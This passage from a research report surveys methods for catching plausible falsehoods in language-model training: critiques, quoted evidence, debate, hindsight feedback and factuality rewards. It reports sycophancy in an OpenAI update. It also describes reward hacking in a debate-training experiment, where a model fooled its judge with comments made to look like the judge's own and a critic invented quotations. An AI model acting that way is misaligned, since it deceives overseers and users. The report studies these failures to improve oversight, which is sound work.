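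Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test that specifically measured sycophancy in models it was about to release, and it released the update because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users could not have caught the fault, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. If people like being agreed with, a more sycophantic model will do better both in training and in the trial. Shapira and colleagues' argument about sycophancy and Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users both predict this.

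The episode is still imperfect evidence about plausible falsehood. OpenAI changed several things at once and presented its explanation as an early assessment. The added reward came from users, not paid raters, and OpenAI's main reward seems to have discouraged flattery. Flattery is also easier to notice than a wrong date. Users soon began sharing absurd examples online, whereas an update that made the model slightly more likely to invent dates could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

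### What has shaped current models

OpenAI's explanation depended on the balance between several rewards, but other parts of training also shape its newer models. The company filters the pretraining text, uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason, and has them work through many examples of how to apply its Model Spec, a written statement of how they should behave. Anthropic similarly has a written constitution and measures how closely its models follow it. Model-generated judgments and tasks with checkable answers also influence training.

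OpenAI adds classifiers for harmful content to its products, along with instructions meant to prevent some kinds of deception. It ran the safety and deception tests described above without these protections, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour. But they can't show which part of the model's training produced that behaviour.

Other training methods could reduce offensiveness more than plausible falsehood, as the common view predicts, even if raters caught both faults equally often. A written rule against slurs applies to almost any text, but no rule can supply a person's birthday if the model never learned it. Rewards for checkable answers could hide this difference by reducing factual errors that raters miss, or widen it if they encourage guessing.

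Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem, because Google's low hallucination rates might come from different raters, different rater instructions, a reward for abstaining or something else.

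## Assisted rating: experiments that help people check answers

Unlike a comparison of deployed models, an experiment can change what raters are able to notice while holding everything else fixed. In the worked example, training would start to discourage the falsehood if help raised raters' detection rate above one in six.

Researchers have given people model-written critiques, quoted sources, search results and other tools, and knowledge of how things turned out. Most of the experiments measured whether people's judgments improved, but did not then train a model on those judgments.

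### Critiques written by a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to write misleading summaries of stories and articles, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and to note what the flaw was. Other raters then listed every fault they could find, some working alone and others with up to eight critiques from a language model.

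Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Raters assisted by critiques made many more complaints, but the share that the summaries' authors judged valid hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it). Valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, or roughly one extra invalid complaint for every two extra valid ones. Across all the summaries in the study, complaints about missing content increased most, while complaints about inaccuracy rose only modestly.

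In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code. They trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to write critiques, and tested it on two sets of bugs. For the first set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and were asked to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries. The second set consisted of ChatGPT's own bugs that raters had already noticed, so it included only bugs that a person could catch.

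The contractors who reviewed the code had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On the natural bugs, contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. These assisted reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but the contractors removed some of its mistakes, so the reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Unassisted contractors' reviews contained fewer still.

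McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down "flawless" answers this much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. There was also no gold label, so a persuasive but mistaken critique would have counted as a success.

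The researchers thought the ideal test would compare models trained with and without assisted ratings, but found it too expensive. They warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to use such critics in its rating process. More than two years later, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case of a leading developer using in production scalable oversight, the general name for such methods.

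### Errors caught and false alarms

A critic that makes more points catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. The worked example shows why the setting matters.

As before, the rater notices the error with probability $d$ and, when going by style, picks the false answer with probability $s$. Now suppose that the rater also wrongly sees an error in the true answer with probability $f$. If exactly one answer seems faulty, the rater picks the other. If both or neither do, the rater goes by style. When the two kinds of mistake are independent, the true answer wins with probability

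$$P = d(1-f) + (1-s)\big[df + (1-d)(1-f)\big]$$

The table uses the detection rates from Saunders and colleagues and keeps $s$ at 0.6. The false alarm rates are invented.

| Help | Errors caught ($d$) | False alarms ($f$) | True answer wins ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 10% | 52% |
| Cautious critic | 45% | 20% | 57% |
| Overzealous critic | 45% | 40% | 47% |

Both critics raise the detection rate by the same amount. The cautious critic strengthens the training signal, but the overzealous one reverses it, so training would favour the falsehood. With these numbers, assistance does more harm than good once false alarms exceed about 31%. A study that reports only the errors caught therefore can't show whether assistance would improve training.

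### Quotations that support false claims

In an older approach, the model supplies evidence for its answer. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and collect passages. Raters could then judge the answer against those passages without researching the question themselves.

The best version of WebGPT answered 75% of the questions in TruthfulQA truthfully, more than GPT-3 did. Web access may explain this as much as better rating does. Nakano and colleagues found that raters still struggled to spot subtle hallucinations, and they warned that their method rewards a model for choosing passages that raters find convincing, even if those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In one answer, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and said that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

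The clearest demonstration that an answer can be plausible and supported by a quotation but still not truthful came from GopherCite, a model that had to support its answers with word-for-word quotations. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. On TruthfulQA, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers passed both tests, but only 22.4% were truthful. The original model, which gave no quotations, was truthful 31.0% of the time, partly because it more often gave uninformative answers.

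GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations were genuine and matched the answers, but a quotation shows only that somebody wrote the words. The reader also has to recognise when the writer was advertising, telling a story, joking or wrong.

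Requiring a model to quote a source can even favor false answers. Few web pages say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the false answer may be easier for a model to support than the true one. The raters' comments suggest that they often knew the claims weren't literally true, but approved them anyway because they were asked whether the claims were supported.

Sparrow, the chatbot in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), also retrieved information during conversations. Retrieval can supply missing facts, but the rater must still decide whether to trust the source.

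### Evidence or a verdict

Raters can instead get evidence from a separate tool, with or without the tool's opinion about the answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They gave 80 crowdworkers claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and others saw a short explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict.

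| Help | Accuracy on all claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

With the explanations, people took about one minute per claim rather than two and a half. But ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by copying them. Showing both the paragraphs and the explanation gave no better results than showing the paragraphs alone.

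The last column matters most for preference training. People who saw a wrong explanation reached the wrong verdict 65% of the time. Training on such verdicts would favour exactly the falsehoods that ChatGPT had missed, even though average accuracy would have improved.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation may simply defer to it. A second DeepMind team, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, looked for forms of help that would avoid this risk in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They had people check 1,918 sentences from real Gemini replies. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, however, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

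The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the fact-checker's verdict, which these raters did not see, was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing the verdict together with the reasoning helped more when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

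The best overall result, 91.3%, came from accepting the fact-checker's confident verdicts and sending the rest to raters who saw the evidence. The same arrangement with unaided raters scored 89.3%. Practice may explain part of this difference, because the unaided ratings came from an earlier round and some raters had done other rounds since. By a still later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Assistance that helps new raters may therefore be wrong for experienced ones.

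Other projects have used tools to produce the comparisons themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested how well different ways of labelling preference pairs matched human-verified labels. On objective tasks, people working without language models matched 81% of the labels, while people guiding language models matched 87%. Adding retrieval of relevant examples raised this to 93%. The verified labels came from the same project, so they may have favoured its methods. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives a language model similar tools, including a web search for each factual claim and code execution, and lets the model make the final choice.

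### When the model does as well alone

If a rater mostly copies the model's advice, a developer could save money by using the model alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a way to help people answer 191 questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. They showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the questions held out for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People learned to accept good suggestions more than to reject bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and that smaller gain could have been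 chance.

In a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that help could make people worse at catching the model's errors. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. One form of help offered three possible answers in random order, with reasons but without the model's confidence. The other split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers the model was confident about.

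Overall accuracy, based on the most common answer among three raters, changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on the questions the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the three answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On a test of deception, when the model's top answer was wrong but the list included the right one, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

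In this study, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions about bias and fairness, while the list of answers lowered it by 26.3 points on 300 factual questions. Help here improved judgments related to offence and worsened judgments of truth. The result is weak evidence about insults, because the bias questions had reference answers on which unaided people often did worse than the model. The helper also had no web search, which put it at a disadvantage on facts. Shi and colleagues caution that differences between the conditions may not be caused by the help itself.

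Model advice can also sway judgments that have no agreed answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous labelling task anchored on a language model's suggestions. If the same happened with judgments of offence, raters would agree more with one another partly because they had all seen the same suggestions.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to model-written help is that the helper may miss the same errors as the model it checks. If both learned the same false date, the helper won't flag it, and a rater may trust the answer more because the check found no errors.

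There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models grade one another, with each grader treating its own answers as correct. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that errors are substantially dependent across more than 350 models. Adding more judges, like adding more raters, therefore won't remove the errors they share. The problem may be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors.

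Recognising a flaw can be easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticise them. Raters found something to criticise in 54% of its summaries without help and in 78% with its critiques. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the model could compare each summary with the original text, whereas a model that has learned the wrong birthday for someone has nothing to compare it with unless it can look the birthday up.

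Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can detect flaws that their written critiques leave out. A model's yes-or-no judgment of whether an answer was flawed was more useful for choosing between answers than its written critiques were. Some of the flaws a model seems to miss may therefore be ones it detects but doesn't describe, and better training of critics could reduce these omissions.

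Human raters can catch some errors that a second model would miss, because their mistakes overlap less with the first model's. In Shi and colleagues' study, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for errors by two models from different companies. On 12.7% of the questions, unaided people were right and Anthropic's Sonnet was wrong. Assistance removed much of this advantage by making people more likely to repeat the model's mistakes. Giving raters independent evidence seems safer than giving them another model's opinion, though a model that selects the evidence can still leave something out.

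### Feedback after the outcome

People sometimes discover an error later without a critic's help. For example, a customer may unpack a television and find that it doesn't have the 8K screen the shop assistant said it had.

In the simulated shop in *RLHS*, immediate ratings had rewarded the assistant for raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues replaced them with hindsight feedback, in which a language model simulates the purchase and its outcome before the customer gives a rating. The simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by misdescribing the product.

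The researchers trained one model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the simulated customer learned something about the outcome. A language model again gave the training feedback, but 200 people then tried the finished assistants, half using each one.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
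| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, although one harmed them on average. Collecting more of these early ratings would hardly have helped to tell the assistants apart. The researchers then trained models on feedback given before and after people knew the outcome, and compared them. This comparison is the most direct evidence that changing what the rater knows can change a model's truthfulness.

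The benefit extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a set of hallucination tests unrelated to the training, the original Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44, where higher is better. The model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the one trained with hindsight scored 0.50.

Hindsight helps raters only if the outcome exposes the falsehood. In the study with real people, participants who didn't buy anything got no further information about the products. An assistant that wrongly talked a customer out of a good purchase could therefore escape a bad rating, much as the booking assistant described earlier learned to put travellers off with doubts about the weather. Many factual errors have no visible outcome. Someone who believes a wrong birth date may never discover the error, so they would have no reason to lower their rating.

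## Debate: experiments with a judge who knows less than the debaters

If nothing that happens later will expose an error in a model's answer, a rater can still learn of it from someone with a reason to look for it. Debate gives a second model that reason by rewarding it for winning an argument against the first.

### The rules and the assumption behind them

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models against each other in a zero-sum debate. Both models answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. After training, developers can use a model's opening answer without running a debate.

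The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, telling the truth is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

Suppose the camping shop from earlier has two models debate whether its tent will keep a customer dry in heavy rain. Both models can read the shop's test reports. The judge can't, but software highlights any words a model has copied exactly from them. The first model says yes and quotes the phrase "completely dry inside". The second says no. It quotes the heading above that phrase, which shows that the result came from the drizzle test, and a later passage about water coming through the seams in heavy rain. The first model replies that the leaking tent was an older version, so the second quotes the product number from the heavy-rain test. To settle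 that point, the judge only has to compare this number with the product number of the tent on sale.

A debate can stay short because it follows a single line of disagreement. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one model counts the primes below a large number. If the count is wrong, it must be wrong for the lower or upper half of the range, and the opponent identifies which half. Repeating this about 20 times reduces a range of a million numbers to one, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. With perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with limited memory but possibly enormous amounts of time. Real models don't debate perfectly, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research should focus on whether a model can learn to give the right answers, as well as whether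 a judge can certify them.

In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge then chose between two digits instead of ten, although the lying program could use whichever wrong digit worked best. The lying program also couldn't misrepresent the pixels it revealed.

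### Questions about a story the judge hasn't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with people. Their 19 participants, mostly students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 6,300 tokens. Two debaters read the story, and one had to defend the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations marked as exact.

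The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of preference training. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants defending the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and often repeated quotations it had already used. It was also bad at deceiving judges, so they did fairly well in consultancy too.

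Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from GPT-4 Turbo by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive one. Their judges were people and a copy of GPT-4 Turbo that couldn't see the story.

| Study and experts | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
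| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues didn't test judges without help, but their judges nearly always began close to even odds.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Preference training also selects answers for winning approval, and the result suggests that this pressure can favour the truth if an equally skilled opponent gets to reply.

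In the worked example's terms, an opponent raises the detection rate $d$ by pointing out the error. The opponent may also lower $s$, the false answer's chance of winning on style, to one half, because two copies of one model should argue about equally well. At that value, missed errors can no longer reverse the training signal. However, $s$ could stay higher if the false answer is attractive in itself.

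### What the hidden text contributes

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and TruthfulQA, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5 models, and the judges were models of equal or lesser ability.

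Debate beat consultancy on all tasks. It clearly beat having the judge answer alone only when an article was hidden from the judge, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better after a debate, but the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 could have been chance. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse after a debate between copies of itself than when it answered alone.

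A judge who hasn't seen the text is close to guessing, so one relevant passage can help a lot. Each debater has a reason to find the passage that damages the other side, and the judge can trust that the quote is real. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, the debaters can only offer reasoning, and the judge has to check it with the same limited skill that made the question hard.

Khan and colleagues tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately. The model judge was less accurate without quotations because the dishonest side could lie more easily. The judge was more accurate when it saw only the quotations than when it also saw the arguments, so in this setting the arguments on balance helped the dishonest side.

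Checking quotations would also have exposed the statistics that Wen and colleagues' trained model made up. If a quotation were genuine but misleading, an opponent could explain why, for example by pointing out that *Fahrenheit 451* is a novel.

In Kenton and colleagues' tests, though, judges who read the article did better than those who heard a debate about it. Debate is therefore most useful when reading the source would take too long. The human debates in Michael and colleagues' study revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

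Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant is told to defend the wrong answer half the time and ordinary models aren't. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, the judge rejected many more of its wrong choices, but also some more of its right ones.

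### Judges with opinions of their own

Raters often have prior opinions about real subjects, but not about an obscure science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%.

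These percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debates and 80 in the consultancies. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The experiment is better evidence that debate corrects some false beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be chance.

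Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate gives better training labels when the judge can see the whole problem. One model solved programming or logic problems, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the judge's false positive rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than when it heard only the solver defend its answer. The judge rejected about as many correct answers either way.

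The other two pairings showed no benefit. Their critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, and the judges tended to repeat the critic's objection instead of checking it. Where debate helped, a single critique gave almost all the benefit, so the back-and-forth may have contributed little.

### Training with an opponent

Those experiments changed how well a judge could label an answer without changing the model that wrote it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters themselves, using questions about a hidden story. Judges became more accurate, but this doesn't establish that the trained model would give truer answers on its own.

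Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured whether the trained model's answers were correct. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and gave eight verdicts, and the solver's reward was the share that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

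Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The model had learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments written to look like the judge's own. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the fairly small gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key.

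The more important result is that accuracy did not fall as training continued. Developers who lack an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't start rewarding convincing errors later on. The experiment also kept the same judge while changing what it could notice, which a test of the rater explanation requires. But the judge was a model and the subject was mathematics, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people who overlook false dates.

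The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, and the researchers had to cap them at 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy also rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They think critics are likely to learn this by default unless developers restrict the players.

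### Flaws that neither side can find

An opponent can refute a lie only by finding what is wrong with it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates on physics problems in which the dishonest debater often escaped refutation by building a long argument for a wrong answer. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither could say which step was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous number that a mathematical test shows to be composite. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some chosen value and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long. They had more trouble telling the false physics arguments from true ones, because true arguments can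 be just as long and an opponent can always claim they contain a mistake somewhere.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten has a 10% chance of finding the error, and otherwise can't tell the argument from a sound one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with arguments whose flaw neither side can locate. One model breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The first model must then pick a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If the argument has a flaw that neither can locate, the second model can give many of the claims low probabilities, and the first can't show which estimate is wrong.

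Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, on average, an honest estimator can beat a false argument without much more computing power than its opponent. In exchange, the judge will reject true arguments whose conclusions depend on very small changes in the probabilities. The proof concerns idealised debaters, and models might not learn to play this way.

The problem matters more for long research reports and large programs than for simple facts, because a mistake about a simple fact, such as a birthday, usually comes without an argument that could hide it.

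### Rhetoric and missing evidence

Judges may also reward the better speaker, though this was rare in Michael and colleagues' study. They attributed only two of the 24 wrong verdicts in the human debates (a total calculated from their percentages) to rhetoric or style. In 11, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in nine, the judge missed a clear argument (some verdicts had several causes). The judges were practised and got feedback after each debate, so hurried raters might do worse.

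Model judges have more obvious weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer arguments and sometimes accepted unverified quotations that it had been told to distrust. A word limit addresses the preference for length because it applies equally to both sides, but it doesn't help when a judge already believes one of the answers. Irving and colleagues recognised this danger and suggested using several judges. Carro and colleagues later found that a weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No voting or discussion method significantly helped groups of models.

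Debaters may also have no evidence to show the judge, since models have learned many things that they can't trace to a source. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to depend on evidence that the judge can verify, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Two copies of one model may share a blind spot, as a model and its critic can.

Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. If one model gave 15 June as Adam Kalai's birthday, the other could say it didn't know and ask for a record. If the first model couldn't produce one, the judge would favour the admission of ignorance, unlike most of the people in Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' experiment. The rule would also penalise a correct date that the model couldn't document. If the judge applied it too strictly, a debater could win any argument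 by saying that nobody can be sure.

### Debating whether something is offensive

Some disagreements about offence are about facts, so debate could expose a dogwhistle in much the same way as it exposes a false claim about a tent. For example, one debater could tell the judge that the 88 in a username stands for "Heil Hitler". The other might reply that the user was born in 1988, and the judge could check whether the user had said so.

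People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a joke about someone's accent is acceptable. Quoting a passage won't settle that disagreement, so the debater who appeals to the judge's standards will probably win. Sap and colleagues found that judgments of racist posts varied with people's beliefs, so a different group of judges could reward the opposite answer. Michael and colleagues caution that debate may work differently on ethical and ideologically charged questions, and Irving and colleagues wondered whether debate could lead people to give up mistaken moral views.

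Developers could make such disputes more factual by writing the standard down. If a rule forbids the model to mock anyone's accent, the debaters can quote the rule and the joke and argue about whether the joke breaks the rule. This might make raters more consistent, but it wouldn't show whether the rule is a good one.

Raters can already see open insults, so they hardly need a debate to catch them. If falsehoods survive preference training mainly because raters miss them, adding an opposing debater should reduce plausible falsehoods much more than open insults.

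## Factuality rewards: experiments that replace the rater's impression with a check

A debate still ends with a judge's opinion, so a side that makes an error may win if the judge can't recognise it. Factuality rewards replace that opinion with a program that checks the model's answer against documents or a known answer. Developers then train the model on the result.

### From an answer to a score

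For long answers, most of these programs use a language model to split the answer into individual claims and a search engine to find passages about each one. A language model then marks each claim as supported or unsupported by the passages. The usual score is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Ada Marsh, an invented botanist, and the answer contains six claims.

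| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh was a botanist | A university page that agrees | Supported |
| She was born in Leeds | The same page | Supported |
| She was born on 15 June 1901 | A page giving 4 October 1901 | Unsupported |
| She kept a diary | Nothing either way | Unsupported |
| Botany is the study of plants | An encyclopedia that agrees | Supported but irrelevant |
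| Many plants need sunlight | An encyclopedia that agrees | Supported but irrelevant |

Four of the six claims have support, so the precision is 67%. Deleting the wrong date would raise it to four out of five, or 80%. Keeping the date and adding four true claims about plants would also raise it to 80%. An answer that said only that Marsh was a botanist would score 100%.

Min and colleagues introduced this kind of scoring for biographies in 2023 and called it FActScore. Later that year, Tian and co-authors used it to train a model. They sampled answers from the model, scored them with FActScore, and paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones for direct preference optimization. The method was the same as in ordinary preference training, except that a checker replaced the rater.

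FLAME (Lin and colleagues, 2024) also changed the supervised stage. For questions of fact, it trained the model on the model's own answers instead of people's, because training on facts a model doesn't know can teach it to make things up. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) lists FLAME's published biography scores for a 70-billion-parameter model. The model scored 44.7 after ordinary supervised training, and preference training for following instructions lowered this to 42.3. It scored 49.5 after FLAME's supervised stage, and FLAME's preference stage, which rewarded factual precision, lowered this to 47.9. All of FLAME's gain therefore came from the supervised examples, and the factuality reward only made the later loss smaller.

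### Checking new answers during training

Tian's team and FLAME scored a fixed set of answers before training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) instead checked new answers as the model produced them. Their checker, VeriScore, was too slow for this at about two minutes per answer. They cut the time to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, with 32 high-end graphics processors for the language models that extracted and verified claims.

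Their reward was

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. The first term is precision, slightly reduced for answers with few claims. The second rewards detail. In the third, $w$ is 1 if a language model prefers the new answer to one from the original model, and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count.

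The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
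| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the least useful answers. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration attorney, then recited correct facts about immigration law. Adding relevance to the reward largely fixed this with little loss of precision, and still halved the number of unsupported claims.

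Automatic judges produced all of these figures. The researchers used different models for training and testing, but no human checked the results. They estimate that a human check would cost about $4 per answer.

They also found that models trained to reason step by step made more factual errors than similar models without that training. DeepSeek-R1's precision averaged 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suggest that this is because the reinforcement learning focused on mathematics and code and neglected factual accuracy. If so, rewarding checkable answers in one subject doesn't automatically make a model truthful in another.

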